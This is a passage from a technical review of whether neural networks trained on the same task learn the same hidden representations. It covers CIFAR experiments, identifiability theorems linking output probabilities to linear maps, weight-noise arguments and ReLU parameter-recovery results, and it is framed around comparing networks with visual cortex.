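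Their proof depends on a linear readout, but a nonlinear readout generally leaves the penultimate layer with more freedom. If the readout can take cube roots before summing, a layer with activations $h$ and a layer with every activation cubed can produce exactly the same logits. A linear readout could not, in general, undo the cubing.

### How much trained pairs had in common

None of this establishes how different two networks will be after ordinary training. Dong and colleagues measured that using six architectures with 5 to 15 layers and two standard collections of 60,000 small colour images each, CIFAR-10 with ten categories and CIFAR-100 with a hundred. They trained three of the architectures on CIFAR-10 only, one on CIFAR-100 only, and two on both. For each combination of architecture and image collection, they trained a pair of networks from different random starting weights and calculated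 the explained variance of a linear map between their penultimate layers.

The average was between 63.4 and 87.5 per cent for the CIFAR-10 pairs, and between 53.6 and 65.9 per cent for the CIFAR-100 pairs. Dong and colleagues call this "relatively large". It is well short of 100 per cent, so none of the pairs had the same representation under their definition. But a pair at 99 per cent would also fail that definition, so the percentages are more informative than whether a pair meets it.

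Some of the disagreement might have come from images that the two networks categorised differently, so Dong and colleagues repeated the calculation using only correctly categorised images. In most cases, the layers differed by about as much as before. They suggest that this is because errors were rare.

Deeper networks generally agreed more. Dong and colleagues tentatively suggest that the task places a fixed requirement on the representation, and that a network with more capacity satisfies it in a more linear form. Six architectures that differ in several ways at once are weak evidence for this. The shallowest network also had larger filters than the others, lacked their batch normalisation (a step that rescales activations during training), and was the only one with a fully connected penultimate layer.

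The lower figures for CIFAR-100 seem to count against the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, since telling a hundred categories apart is presumably harder than telling ten apart. However, the two datasets also differ in the number of training images per category, with 500 in CIFAR-100 and 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

Dong and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 images, with a standard deviation of up to a tenth of the full range of pixel values. At the highest noise level, accuracy fell notably, but the explained variance did not change much. The two networks in a pair therefore kept responding similarly to the images even as they misclassified more of them. This suggests that their similarity did not depend on classifying the images correctly, and it may have come partly from their shared architecture or training images.

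When Dong and colleagues varied the number of test images from 1,000 to 10,000, the explained variance stabilised at around 3,000 images. This is encouraging for neuroscience because the 2014 study of IT used 5,760 images, although the number needed presumably depends on the size of the layers.

Dong and colleagues also measured selectivity with kurtosis, a statistic that is high for units that respond strongly to a few images and weakly to the rest. When they compared only the most selective 10 per cent of each network's units, the explained variance was lower than for the whole layers, and it rose as they included less selective units. They conclude that selectivity influences how well two networks agree. But a regression with fewer units usually explains less, whichever units they are. They describe no comparison with random groups of units of the same size, so the smaller number of units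 could explain some or all of the result.

### Networks that can differ and networks that do

Another pair of networks was designed to differ. An appendix to Dong and colleagues' preprint describes the method, which starts by training network A normally and recording its logits for every training image. The next steps are to apply an increasing nonlinear function to those logits, choose a readout for network B (A's own will work), and use the pseudo-inverse of the readout to calculate the penultimate activations B should have. B is then trained to produce those activations.

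In the actual experiment, B's loss combined this target with the usual categorisation loss. The function was $f(x) = |x|\sqrt{x}$, which raises positive logits to the power of 1.5 but, as printed, has no real value for negative logits. With the smallest architecture on CIFAR-10, the explained variance between A and B was 51.2 per cent, at least 12 points lower than for any ordinary CIFAR-10 pair.

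This shows in practice that networks with similar accuracy can be trained to represent objects differently. It isn't evidence about what categorisation training does on its own, because B's loss directly constrained its hidden units. The pairs that differed only in their starting weights do bear on that question, and their representations were more similar.

The trained pairs also agreed far more than the mathematics requires. In the null-space construction, $g$ can be any size. If it is large and unrelated to the original activations, it can account for nearly all the variation in the new layer, and a linear map from the old layer will then explain almost none of it. Explained variance can therefore be close to zero even when two networks have the same input–output function, and so the same accuracy. The trained pairs reached between 54 and 88 per cent, so something other than equal accuracy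 must have made them similar. The two members of each pair had the same architecture, images and training method, and these experiments do not show which of those was responsible.

The 2018 commentary quotes a reply from researchers who use the goal-driven approach, who said that not just any network trained on an arbitrary categorisation task would reproduce the features of the visual system. Dong, Wang and Hu understood them to be blaming a lack of variation in the training images. The commentary answers that random starting weights are part of how networks learn and have nothing to do with variation in the images. The 2020 paper goes further and says that more training data cannot completely remove the non-uniqueness, "at least in theory".

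This claim is correct about which solutions exist, because the null-space change leaves the output the same for every possible image, so no number of extra labelled photographs could rule it out. The claim is much less certain for trained networks. More varied images might lead different training runs to more similar representations even though other solutions remain available, and Dong and colleagues did not test this.

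Dong and colleagues call their work a "theoretical reminder" and say they don't oppose using deep networks to model the brain. They advise choosing the architecture carefully. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte had found, as Dong and colleagues read them, that a representation resembling IT cortex supports good object recognition. Dong and colleagues reply that the converse need not be true, since many different representations can support equally good recognition. The existence of alternatives is enough to establish that. But the experiments involved no brain recordings, so they don't show that any of these networks, even the one trained to be different, resembled IT less than its partner did.

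## What the output probabilities determine about the last hidden layer

Dong and colleagues' nonlinear change to the logits keeps every decision but alters the probabilities. It therefore leaves open whether two networks whose category probabilities match on every image must have the same penultimate layer. A theorem shows that they must, up to a linear map, if they have more categories than penultimate units and use them in sufficiently varied ways. Most object classifiers have far fewer categories than units, so their probabilities determine only part of the layer.

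### From equal probabilities to a linear map

Softmax hides only one thing about the logits, a constant added to all of them. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is exactly the difference between the two logits. If $w_k$ is the row of readout weights for category $k$, and category 0 is an arbitrary reference, then

$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_0} = z_k - z_0 = (w_k - w_0)\cdot h + (b_k - b_0).$$

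When two networks give the same probabilities for an image, the left side is the same for both, so the right sides must be equal. Each category other than the reference gives one linear equation relating the first network's activations $h$ to the second network's activations $h'$.

Suppose one network has a last hidden layer of two units and a readout without biases, with weights (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (0, 0) for "car". An image with activations $h = (2, 1)$ gets the logits 2, 1 and 0. A second network has weights (1, 1) for "cat" and the same weights as the first for the other two categories. It gives the same probabilities only if its activations $h'$ satisfy $h'_1 + h'_2 = h_1$ and $h'_2 = h_2$. The only solution is $h' = (h_1 - h_2,\; h_2)$, which is (1, 1) for this image. The same formula holds for every image, so an invertible linear map relates the two representations.

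Roeder, Metz and Kingma, in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020), proved the general result, and Nielsen and colleagues restate it for readouts without biases. (Biases would add only a shift.) Both networks have $M$ penultimate units. Let $L$ be the square matrix whose columns are $M$ of the first network's weight differences $w_k - w_0$, and let $L'$ be the same for the second network. The equations become

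$$L^{\top}h = L'^{\top}h'.$$

If $L$ is invertible, then $h = Ah'$ with $A = (L^{\top})^{-1}L'^{\top}$. If the first network's activations $h$ also vary in $M$ independent directions from image to image, then $A$ must be invertible. If it were not, $Ah'$ could vary in only fewer than $M$ independent directions.

The proof therefore requires variety in both the categories and the images, which Nielsen and colleagues call the diversity condition. There must be $M+1$ categories for which subtracting one category's weight vector from each of the others gives $M$ linearly independent vectors, and $M+1$ images whose activations meet the same requirement. Only one of the two networks has to satisfy the condition.

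The equations hold for each image separately, so the argument works for any set of images on which the probabilities match and the activations vary in all $M$ directions. It does not extend to other images, so networks that match only on photographs could still differ on drawings. The theorem covers only the layer that feeds the readout, although Nelson and colleagues extend a weaker version to earlier layers.

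### Too few categories

A network with $K$ categories has $K-1$ weight differences, so diversity requires $K$ to be at least $M+1$. Language models meet this requirement easily. Nielsen and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, which chooses the next fragment of text from about 50,000 possibilities, while its representation has only on the order of thousands of dimensions.

Object classifiers usually have more penultimate units than categories. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 penultimate units, so with ten categories its probabilities depend on at most 9 directions. ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same type, has 2,048 units, and with ImageNet's 1,000 categories its probabilities depend on at most 999 directions. Activity can change along the remaining directions, at least 503 in ResNet-18 and 1,049 in ResNet-50, without altering any probability. These directions include the whole null space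 of the readout and usually one more, along which all the logits rise or fall by the same amount.

Having enough categories does not guarantee diversity. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two units and three categories, whose weight vectors are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first unit adds the same amount to every logit, so softmax cancels it and only the second unit affects the probabilities. Adding a cosine term to the first unit's activity does not change the probabilities, but no linear map relates the new representation to the old one.

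Their main theorem describes what equal probabilities determine when diversity fails. They state it for language models, but the algebra is the same for any classifier with a linear readout and a softmax. They project each network's activations onto a subspace that preserves everything in them that affects the probabilities. If the activations vary in every direction of the layer, this is the subspace spanned by the weight differences. Two networks give the same probabilities if and only if an invertible linear map relates their projected activations and a matching map relates their projected weight differences.

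The two layers can have different numbers of units, but their projected subspaces must have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the effective complexity of the model. With $K$ categories, this dimension is at most $K-1$. When diversity holds and the layers have equal width, the projection removes nothing, and the earlier theorem follows as a special case.

The null-space argument shows that activity in directions the readout ignores can change freely. The "if and only if" in this theorem means that the layer can otherwise vary only along the single direction that moves all the logits together and by linear maps within the projected subspace. For two ten-category networks with 512 penultimate units each, equal probabilities guarantee linear agreement in at most 9 directions. Linear predictivity between the whole layers could still be anywhere from poor to perfect, depending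 on how much of the variance lies in those directions and how well the two networks agree in the others.

Activity along those few directions can still vary within a category. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.24 for one photograph of a cat and 0.02 for another. Any network with the same probabilities must also have different last-layer activity for the two photographs, although both are labelled "cat". Matching probabilities is therefore a much stronger requirement than matching labels, and it constrains some of the within-category structure that the 2014 study found useful for predicting IT.

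Neuroscientists often conclude that a layer represents a property, such as an object's position, when a linear readout can extract it. Marconato and colleagues prove that, among language models with the same output probabilities, certain linear properties hold in all models or in none, provided the properties depend only on the projected subspaces. The same algebra applies to position. If a linear readout can extract position from the 9 directions that affect the probabilities, one can do so in every network with those probabilities. If the readout needs any of the other 503 directions, another network with the same probabilities may not represent position at all.

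### When the probabilities are only nearly equal

Marconato and colleagues observe that two models would have identical probabilities if both could express the true distribution and training found the best solution for each. When every photograph has one correct label, the true probabilities are one and zero, which softmax can only approach. Two trained models may therefore have only nearly equal probabilities, so it matters whether this implies that their layers are nearly equivalent.

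The usual measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one image it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{p'_k},$$

and for two networks it is the average over images. It is zero only if all the probabilities match. Doubling the logits 2, 1 and 0, for example, produces a divergence of 0.16 from the original probabilities.

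Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small divergence does not guarantee linear equivalence, even between networks that satisfy the diversity condition. In the first network they construct, every category's weight vector has the same length $\rho$, and each image's activations make a smaller angle with its own category's weight vector than with any other. The second network is the same, except that some categories' weight vectors are swapped, along with the clusters of activations for their images.

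A layer of two units is enough to show this. In the first network, the weight vectors for "cat", "dog", "car" and "ship" point to 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees on a circle. In the second, "dog" and "car" trade places. No linear map, even with a shift, can carry one set of clusters onto the other. Cat is opposite car and dog is opposite ship in the first network, so the midpoints of these two pairs coincide. A linear map would keep the midpoints together, but they are apart in the second network.

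If a photograph of a cat has activations of length 1 that point to 20 degrees in both networks, then with $\rho = 3$ both give "cat" a probability of 0.84. The first gives "dog" 0.14 and "car" 0.003, and the second swaps those two values. With the same activations but $\rho = 18$, the runner-up's probability is about 2 in 100,000 in either network, so which category comes second hardly affects the output probabilities.

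Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of this kind with two-unit layers. As $\rho$ rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation, which would be 1 for linearly equivalent layers, stayed between 0.0004 and 0.0010.

The exact theorem uses the logarithm of every probability, however small, whereas KL divergence weights each logarithm by its probability. Suppose two networks give "ship" probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion for the same photograph of a cat. The logarithms differ by 6.9, which can correspond to a large difference in activations, but the "ship" term adds only about 0.000007 to the divergence.

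The same construction drives the cross-entropy loss of both networks towards zero when every image has a single label. Two networks can therefore get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss without becoming linearly equivalent. The argument requires $\rho$ to grow without limit, which a penalty on large weights would discourage.

Exchanging categories has less effect in a wide layer. When a layer has at least $K-1$ dimensions, the centres of $K$ categories can lie in general position, as three points do when they form a triangle. A linear map with a shift can then carry them onto any other such arrangement, so exchanging "dog" and "car" would leave the category centres linearly equivalent. The scatter of images around the centres can still differ. In their proof for exactly $M+1$ categories, Nielsen and colleagues turn one category's whole cluster through a right angle and leave the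 others in place. But their near-zero correlations come from layers with only two units, and do not estimate how far apart the corresponding directions would be in an ordinary classifier.

### Retrained networks with two-unit layers

Nielsen and colleagues also looked for the same effect in networks that they had trained rather than built by hand. They trained ten copies of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, with the penultimate layer reduced to two units so that they could plot every image as a point in a plane. The images of each category formed a cluster, and the clusters lay around a ring.

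In all ten copies, automobiles were next to trucks and cats were next to dogs. Aeroplanes were next to birds in five copies, but in four others frogs came between them. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that separating very similar categories would harm performance, and that other categories have several equally good positions.

In one pair of copies, the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in the first network and between automobiles and horses in the second. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their average canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is good evidence that training can produce networks with similar losses and different representations.

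The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, higher than for any of the simulated pairs, so this comparison is not evidence about networks with nearly equal probabilities. A two-unit layer is also atypical. Its ten categories have to lie in a plane, where each can have only two neighbours on the ring, so networks can differ in how they order the categories. This ambiguity need not arise in a layer with hundreds of units.

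### A distance that does limit dissimilarity

Since KL divergence nearly ignores unlikely categories, Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that gives them full weight. Its main ingredient, for a category $k$, is

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p_k(x)}{\psi_k} - \frac{\log p'_k(x)}{\psi'_k}\right]},$$

where the variance is over images $x$, and $\psi_k$ is the standard deviation, also over images, of $\log p_k - \log p_0$. Dividing by $\psi_k$ puts the two networks on a common scale. The full distance takes the largest such value across categories, together with a similar term that compares images across categories and two small terms that make it a proper metric.

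If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, and the networks satisfy a slightly stronger form of the diversity condition, then the dissimilarity of their representations is at most $2M\epsilon$. The dissimilarity score compares the layers through their standardised logit differences, and is zero when the two sets agree up to a rotation. In the simulated pairs, the new distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence went to zero, so it correctly reflected the difference between the layers.

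The guarantee is weak in practice. The dissimilarity score cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for two units and would be about 0.001 for 512. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, which is above both. The bound is also loose, as Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge. When they added noise to one network's activations until the distance reached about 0.25, the dissimilarity stayed below 0.1, although the bound would have allowed almost 1. The diversity requirement also excludes ordinary object classifiers, whose logit differences carry no information about most of the layer.

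Larger networks may learn more similar representations even without such a guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to sort points in a plane into 4, 6, 10 or 18 categories by angle, using hidden layers of 16 to 256 units and twenty seeds per setting. Among networks with over 90 per cent accuracy, those with wider hidden layers had more similar representations, and their output probabilities were closer under the new distance. Roeder and colleagues also report that representations moved towards linear equivalence as they increased network capacity and the amount of training data.

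The planar experiment varied the width of the earlier layers but kept the representation at two units. It therefore suggests that greater capacity helps training find similar solutions when there are more categories than dimensions. Widening the penultimate layer, however, adds directions that the probabilities do not constrain.

### Can categorisation recover the causes of the images?

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) prove in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* that, under certain assumptions about how images arise, a network that minimises cross-entropy recovers the hidden causes of those images up to a linear map. Any two such networks would then be linearly equivalent to each other.

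They assume that a list of $d$ numbers, $z$, describes everything that varies from image to image, and that $z$ always lies on a sphere. Each category $c$ has a central point $v_c$ on the sphere. The $z$ values of its images are scattered symmetrically around that point, following a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve wrapped onto the sphere. A fixed process turns each $z$ into an image, and no two values of $z$ produce the same image. They also assume that there are enough categories, with central points sufficiently spread out, and that training reaches the global minimum of the loss.

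These assumptions lead back to the same linear equations. If the categories are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true probability of category $c$ as

$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{e^{\kappa\, v_c\cdot z}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa\, v_j\cdot z}},$$

where $\kappa$ measures how tightly images cluster around their category's central point. This is a softmax applied to a linear readout of $z$. A network with the lowest possible loss must reproduce these probabilities, so its activations stand in the same relation to $z$ as the activations of two networks with equal probabilities do to each other.

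Reizinger and colleagues first prove their result for DIET, a training method that gives every training image its own label, and then treat ordinary categorisation as a special case. For DIET, if the readout's weight vectors must all have length one, the network recovers $z$ up to a rotation and a common change of scale, which would also determine the relative distances between images. Without the length restriction, it recovers $z$ only up to a linear map.

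The requirement for enough well-spread categories serves the same purpose as the diversity condition. With ten categories, the differences between central points span at most nine dimensions, so the probabilities cannot determine more than nine dimensions of $z$ in this way. The requirement also rules out causes unrelated to category. If cats, cars and ships are all equally likely to appear on the left or the right of a photograph, knowing an object's position does not help to identify it. The central points then do not differ along the dimension for position, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the network to recover it.

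Reizinger and colleagues recovered the hidden causes in simulated data that satisfied their assumptions. They also reported linear recovery on DisLib, a standard benchmark for this kind of task, and found that linear readouts could extract stand-ins for such causes from networks trained on ImageNet. These results suggest that training a network to categorise objects can preserve information beyond their categories. But linear readouts can recover the same property from two layers that differ in everything else, so successful readouts do not show that the whole representation is unique.

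Nielsen and colleagues object to relying on this theorem alone, because it applies only to networks at the exact minimum of the loss. They construct networks whose loss is arbitrarily close to the minimum but whose representations are not linearly equivalent. They therefore argue that further assumptions may be needed to expect similar representations from practical training.

This objection is stronger when the correct labels are less uncertain. In Reizinger and colleagues' model, the categories overlap, so every category has a nonzero true probability for every image. If none of these probabilities is very small, a network with nearly the lowest possible loss must get all their logarithms nearly right, so its activations must be close to a linear function of $z$. As the categories become more distinct, the probabilities of wrong answers shrink towards zero, and errors in their logarithms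 affect the loss less. Clear photographs of cats and cars are much closer to the case of distinct categories.

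## What the input–output function determines about earlier layers

Matching the whole input–output function is stricter than matching the probabilities on a set of photographs. Even two networks that match on every input can have very different hidden layers if they have more units than they need to compute the function. If they have no extra units, the function can determine what every unit responds to, but not how strongly it responds.

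### Changes that leave the output alone

Braun and colleagues describe five ways to change a ReLU network's weights without affecting its output:

- Swap two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights.
- Multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.
- Duplicate a unit, and halve the outgoing weights of both copies.
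- Add a unit with any incoming weights at all and outgoing weights of zero, so that the next layer does not read it.
- Change first-layer weights along input directions that never occur in the data. If a corner pixel is black (zero) in every image, the weights from that pixel can take any value.

Unlike the other changes, the change to the corner pixel's weights preserves the output only for images in which that pixel is black. It also leaves the hidden activations for those images unchanged, so it matters only for new kinds of input.

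The other changes preserve the output for every input, and all of them except reordering can alter the distances between stimuli. The squared distance between two stimuli $x$ and $y$ is a sum over units:

$$d(x,y)^2 = \sum_i \big(h_i(x) - h_i(y)\big)^2.$$

Rescaling a unit changes its term, as in the earlier example of a stretched axis. Replacing a unit with three copies multiplies its term by three. Adding a unit whose output no later layer uses adds a new term, which can be anything a unit in that position can compute.

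Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, compiled a longer list of changes that preserve the input–output function of networks with one hidden layer. It includes adding groups of identical units whose outgoing weights cancel. They proved that, apart from reordering units, every change on the list only adds, duplicates or scales unit responses in the hidden layer.

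### Four kinds of solution in a linear network

Braun and colleagues worked out this freedom exactly for a network simple enough to solve, with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. Its hidden activations are $W_1x$ and its output is $W_2W_1x$. The training loss is mean squared error, so the network does not model categorisation with cross-entropy. The hidden layer must have at least as many units as the input or the output, whichever is smaller.

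Many pairs of $W_1$ and $W_2$ reach the lowest possible training error. Braun and colleagues distinguish four families of these pairs, according to what else the weights minimise. In the table, $X$ contains the training inputs.

| Family | Also minimises | Distances between training inputs in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | almost free |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$ | almost free |
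| Minimum representation norm | $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | unique |
| Minimum weight norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | unique |

General solutions give the same outputs for the training inputs, but they can differ on inputs that point in directions absent from the training data. Least-squares solutions all compute the same function on every input. Yet their hidden representations of the training inputs can vary exactly as freely as those of general solutions, so in this setting, fixing the network's outputs on all other inputs does not constrain these representations further.

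Part of this freedom comes from invertible linear maps that the readout reverses. The hidden layer can also carry task-irrelevant information about the input, as long as the readout can cancel it.

In both minimum-norm families, the hidden layer is unique up to a rotation. The distances between hidden representations generally differ between the two families, although the families coincide when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

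Braun and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. The input for each item is a random vector, and the target output marks the branches that contain the item. In one of the general solutions, the hidden activations for all the items form the shape of an elephant. The network still gives the right answers, but the distances between its hidden activations do not reflect the hierarchy.

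If the input vectors are linearly independent, then for any table of hidden activations, some $W_1$ will produce it. If the patterns for different items in that table are also linearly independent, some $W_2$ will turn them into the correct outputs. With the minimum representation norm, by contrast, items that are close in the hierarchy are also close in the hidden layer. With the minimum weight norm, the distances depend on both the hierarchy and the similarities among the input vectors.

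Braun and colleagues also let the weights drift randomly within the least-squares and minimum-norm families, then compared the resulting networks using standard measures. Linear predictivity depended mainly on which families the two networks came from, and much less on whether they computed the same function. Least-squares networks were good predictors because their hidden layers carried extra information about the input. Minimum-norm networks predicted least-squares networks poorly.

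Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlations involving least-squares networks varied unpredictably as the weights drifted, even when the input–output function stayed fixed, whereas correlations between minimum-norm networks were constant.

### Why noise in the weights matters

In the linear network, neither good performance on new data nor tolerance of noisy inputs favours particular hidden layers, because both depend only on the product $W_2W_1$. Adding random noise to the inputs raises the expected loss in proportion to $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$. Minimising this loss favours least-squares solutions, whose hidden layers are still almost unconstrained. Minimising the error on a second set of data also constrains only the product.

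Noise in the weights is different. If the weights become $W_1+\Xi_1$ and $W_2+\Xi_2$, where $\Xi_1$ and $\Xi_2$ are small and random, the output changes by approximately

$$\Xi_2W_1x + W_2\,\Xi_1x.$$

Large hidden activations $W_1x$ amplify the noise in the readout, and large readout weights amplify the noise in the first layer. When the noise in each layer is scaled appropriately, the expected loss is a constant plus a multiple of $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$. Only solutions with the minimum representation norm minimise this sum, and they all have the same distances between hidden representations.

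A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs shows the size of the effect. Its task is to copy its inputs, which are uncorrelated and have a mean of zero and a variance of one. One solution uses the identity matrix for both layers. Another uses

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix},$$

and since $W_2W_1$ is the identity matrix, it gives the same output for every input. In the hidden layer of the identity network, the stimuli (1,0) and (0,1) are both at distance 1 from (0,0). In the other network their distances are 10 and 0.1.

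Noise in the inputs has the same effect on both networks, but noise in the weights adds about 50 times more loss to the second network, because its squared weights add up to 200.02, compared with 4 in the identity network. If every weight receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected loss (half the squared error) rises from 0 to about 0.04 in the identity network and to about 2 in the other, which is about twice the loss of a network that always outputs zero.

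This rules out extreme stretching, but it is a weak constraint near the optimum. If the first layer stretches one axis by 10 per cent and shrinks the other by the same factor, the squared weights add up to 4.07 instead of 4, but one of the two distances is 21 per cent longer than the other. A system robust enough for practical purposes may therefore have distances that differ moderately from the optimal ones.

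Braun and colleagues suggest that a need for robust weights could help explain why brains and artificial networks often end up with similar representations. They describe this as a bias towards certain solutions, not a general principle, and say it needs justification in each case.

### Elephants in a digit classifier

To test whether the results extend to nonlinear networks, Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to categorise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, arranged as a table, looked like a picture of two elephants. They constrained the optimisation so that the network's label for every training image stayed the same.

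The elephant network shows that the training labels determine little about earlier layers. Its constraint did not cover the probabilities or the labels of new images, so it leaves open what the full input–output function determines. Braun and colleagues tested this with changes that preserve the function exactly, and these also produced a hidden layer whose distances no longer reflected the digit categories.

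They then added noise to eight trained networks and to altered copies of them. Noise in the input harmed only the copies with changed weights along unseen input directions, because the noise activated those weights. Noise in the weights harmed copies with rescaled, duplicated or unread units more than it harmed the originals. In an unread unit, for example, noise makes the outgoing weights nonzero, so the unit's activity affects the output. Duplication was less harmful than the other two changes because the noise partly averages out across the duplicated units.

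These results match the theory for linear networks, but the comparison covers only a few deliberate alterations of one kind of network. Braun and colleagues note that nobody can yet describe all the solutions of a general nonlinear network, even one with a single hidden layer.

### How far the distances can move

Theiss and colleagues extended the analysis to all the nonlinear networks that can be made from a given network by applying the changes in their catalogue. They compared representations using a version of RSA that correlates tables of dot products between the responses to each pair of stimuli.

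One of their examples is XOR, a task with two binary inputs in which the answer is "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. Training from random starting weights produced six different ReLU networks with two hidden units. These fall into two families that both solve the task but compute different functions on other inputs. The hidden layers of networks from different families were nearly uncorrelated.

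Theiss and colleagues then added a hidden unit to one of these networks. The unit's responses resembled the geometry of the opposite family, but the rest of the network did not use its output. After they duplicated the unit and scaled up both copies, the copies dominated the distances in the hidden layer. The network still computed the same function, but its hidden layer now resembled that of a network with a different function.

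The same method works for any two ReLU networks with one hidden layer and the same inputs. A digit classifier could contain all the hidden units of a network that estimates brightness, with their outgoing weights set to zero. If those units are active enough, the classifier's RSA correlation with the brightness network can be arbitrarily close to 1.

For a given function, the range of possible RSA scores against a fixed reference grows with the width of the hidden layer, up to a limit that does not depend on the function. If the stimuli are affinely independent (none is a weighted combination of the others with weights that sum to one), the scores can come arbitrarily close to both 1 and −1 for any reference, including brain recordings. Stimuli are typically affinely independent when their number is at most one more than the number of input values, as is often the case with high-resolution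 images.

However, the theorem guarantees this full range only when a network has $P(P-1)/2 - 1$ more units than the smallest network in the same group needs, where $P$ is the number of stimuli. That comes to 4,949 extra units for 100 images, and about 16.6 million for the 5,760 images that Yamins and colleagues showed to macaques in 2014. Fewer units may be enough. But for networks of ordinary size and large sets of images, the theorem is better evidence that distances can vary than that they can vary without limit.

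Minimising the weight norm can remove this freedom, as it can in linear networks. It fixes the scale of each ReLU unit, because the sum of squared weights is smallest when the unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length. It also eliminates units with no effect on the output, since their weights only add to the sum. Under certain conditions, which all six XOR networks meet, the resulting geometry is unique and does not depend on the layer's width. Each unit then influences the distances between representations in proportion to its contribution to the output.

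### Recovering a ReLU network from its function

Other work seems to support the opposite conclusion. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that a function can determine all the weights of the network that computes it, up to reordering and rescaling of units. Their theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks of any depth whose input and hidden layers each have at least two units.

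The proof uses the shape of the function, which for a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at creases. A crease appears where a unit switches on or off. With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer creates a crease along a straight line, and each unit in the next layer creates a crease that bends where it crosses a first-layer line. The position of a crease determines a unit's incoming weights up to scale, and the bends show which units come earlier.

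The word "most" in the title refers to architectures. For each architecture covered, Grillo and Montúfar prove that some settings of the weights are recoverable and remain recoverable after any sufficiently small change. The proof does not establish what share of all possible settings is recoverable. Grillo and Montúfar also show that weights can be unrecoverable even when no unit can be removed, by constructing such networks whose weights can vary continuously without changing the function.

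Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, do give a share, for networks with two hidden layers in which the first has at least two units and no more units than there are inputs. Apart from exceptional cases with zero volume, recovery fails only if the weights and biases entering the second hidden layer have one of three sign patterns:

- A unit has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias. Its inputs are never negative, so it never responds.
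- A unit has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias. It never switches off, so it creates no crease of its own.
- One first-layer unit has positive weights to every second-layer unit, and all the other weights and biases are negative. The first-layer unit's threshold can then shift, with the second-layer biases compensating.

With $n_1$ and $n_2$ units in the two hidden layers, the recoverable share of weights is at least

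$$1 - n_2\,2^{-n_1} - n_1\,2^{-n_1n_2}.$$

For two layers of ten units, this lower bound is 99.0 per cent and a separate upper bound is 99.5 per cent. For two layers of two units, the bounds are 37.5 and 76.6 per cent. These figures apply when positive and negative weights are equally likely. Training may favour some sign patterns, so the figures are not estimates for trained networks.

None of these theorems covers the convolutional networks that neuroscientists usually compare with the visual cortex. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the question as answered for fully connected networks with some smooth nonlinearities but only partly answered for ReLU. Depth is one difficulty. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct a network with three hidden layers in which each pair of neighbouring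 layers can be recovered from the function that the pair computes, but the three layers together can't be recovered from the function that they compute.

### Why both results hold

The recovery theorems compare a network only with others of the same architecture, and they apply to weights for which every unit affects the output. Theiss and colleagues allow the hidden layer to grow, and most of the freedom they find comes from units that don't affect the output. Such a unit creates no crease in the function, so even complete knowledge of the function could not reveal what the unit responds to.

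The recovery theorems are also compatible with the argument from the null space of the readout, despite the apparent conflict. Two penultimate units could split their activity differently without changing the logit for "cat", but the network would generally need additional units in its earlier layers to do this. If the units compute $\max(0,u)$ and $\max(0,v)$, their sum has one crease where $u=0$ and another where $v=0$, so someone who knows the logit for *every* input can find both creases and work out what each unit computes.

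A linear network has no creases, so the next layer can undo any invertible mixing of the hidden units without changing the input–output function. The nonlinearity rules out such mixing but still allows units to be rescaled. If two networks meet the conditions of the recovery theorems and compute the same function, their units have the same tuning, apart from scale. Linear regression would then predict each network's activations perfectly from the other's, but their RDMs could still differ considerably.

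Knowing the function everywhere requires knowing its output for every possible pattern of pixels, including random noise as well as photographs. Networks that agree on a finite set of images may have creases in different places between those images. The agreement must also be exact. If a unit's outgoing weights are a billion times smaller than usual, its creases are far too shallow to measure, but the unit might still dominate the distances in its layer if its incoming weights are a thousand times larger than usual.

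For the weights they cover, the recovery theorems show that two networks with the same number of units must have the same units if they compute exactly the same function. Networks trained from different seeds rarely do, so the theorems do not imply that their units will match. Because the theorems apply only to networks with equal numbers of units, spare capacity matters for any argument for uniqueness, including Yamins and Nayebi's, which assumes that networks have no spare units.

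### Preserving distances all the way to the output

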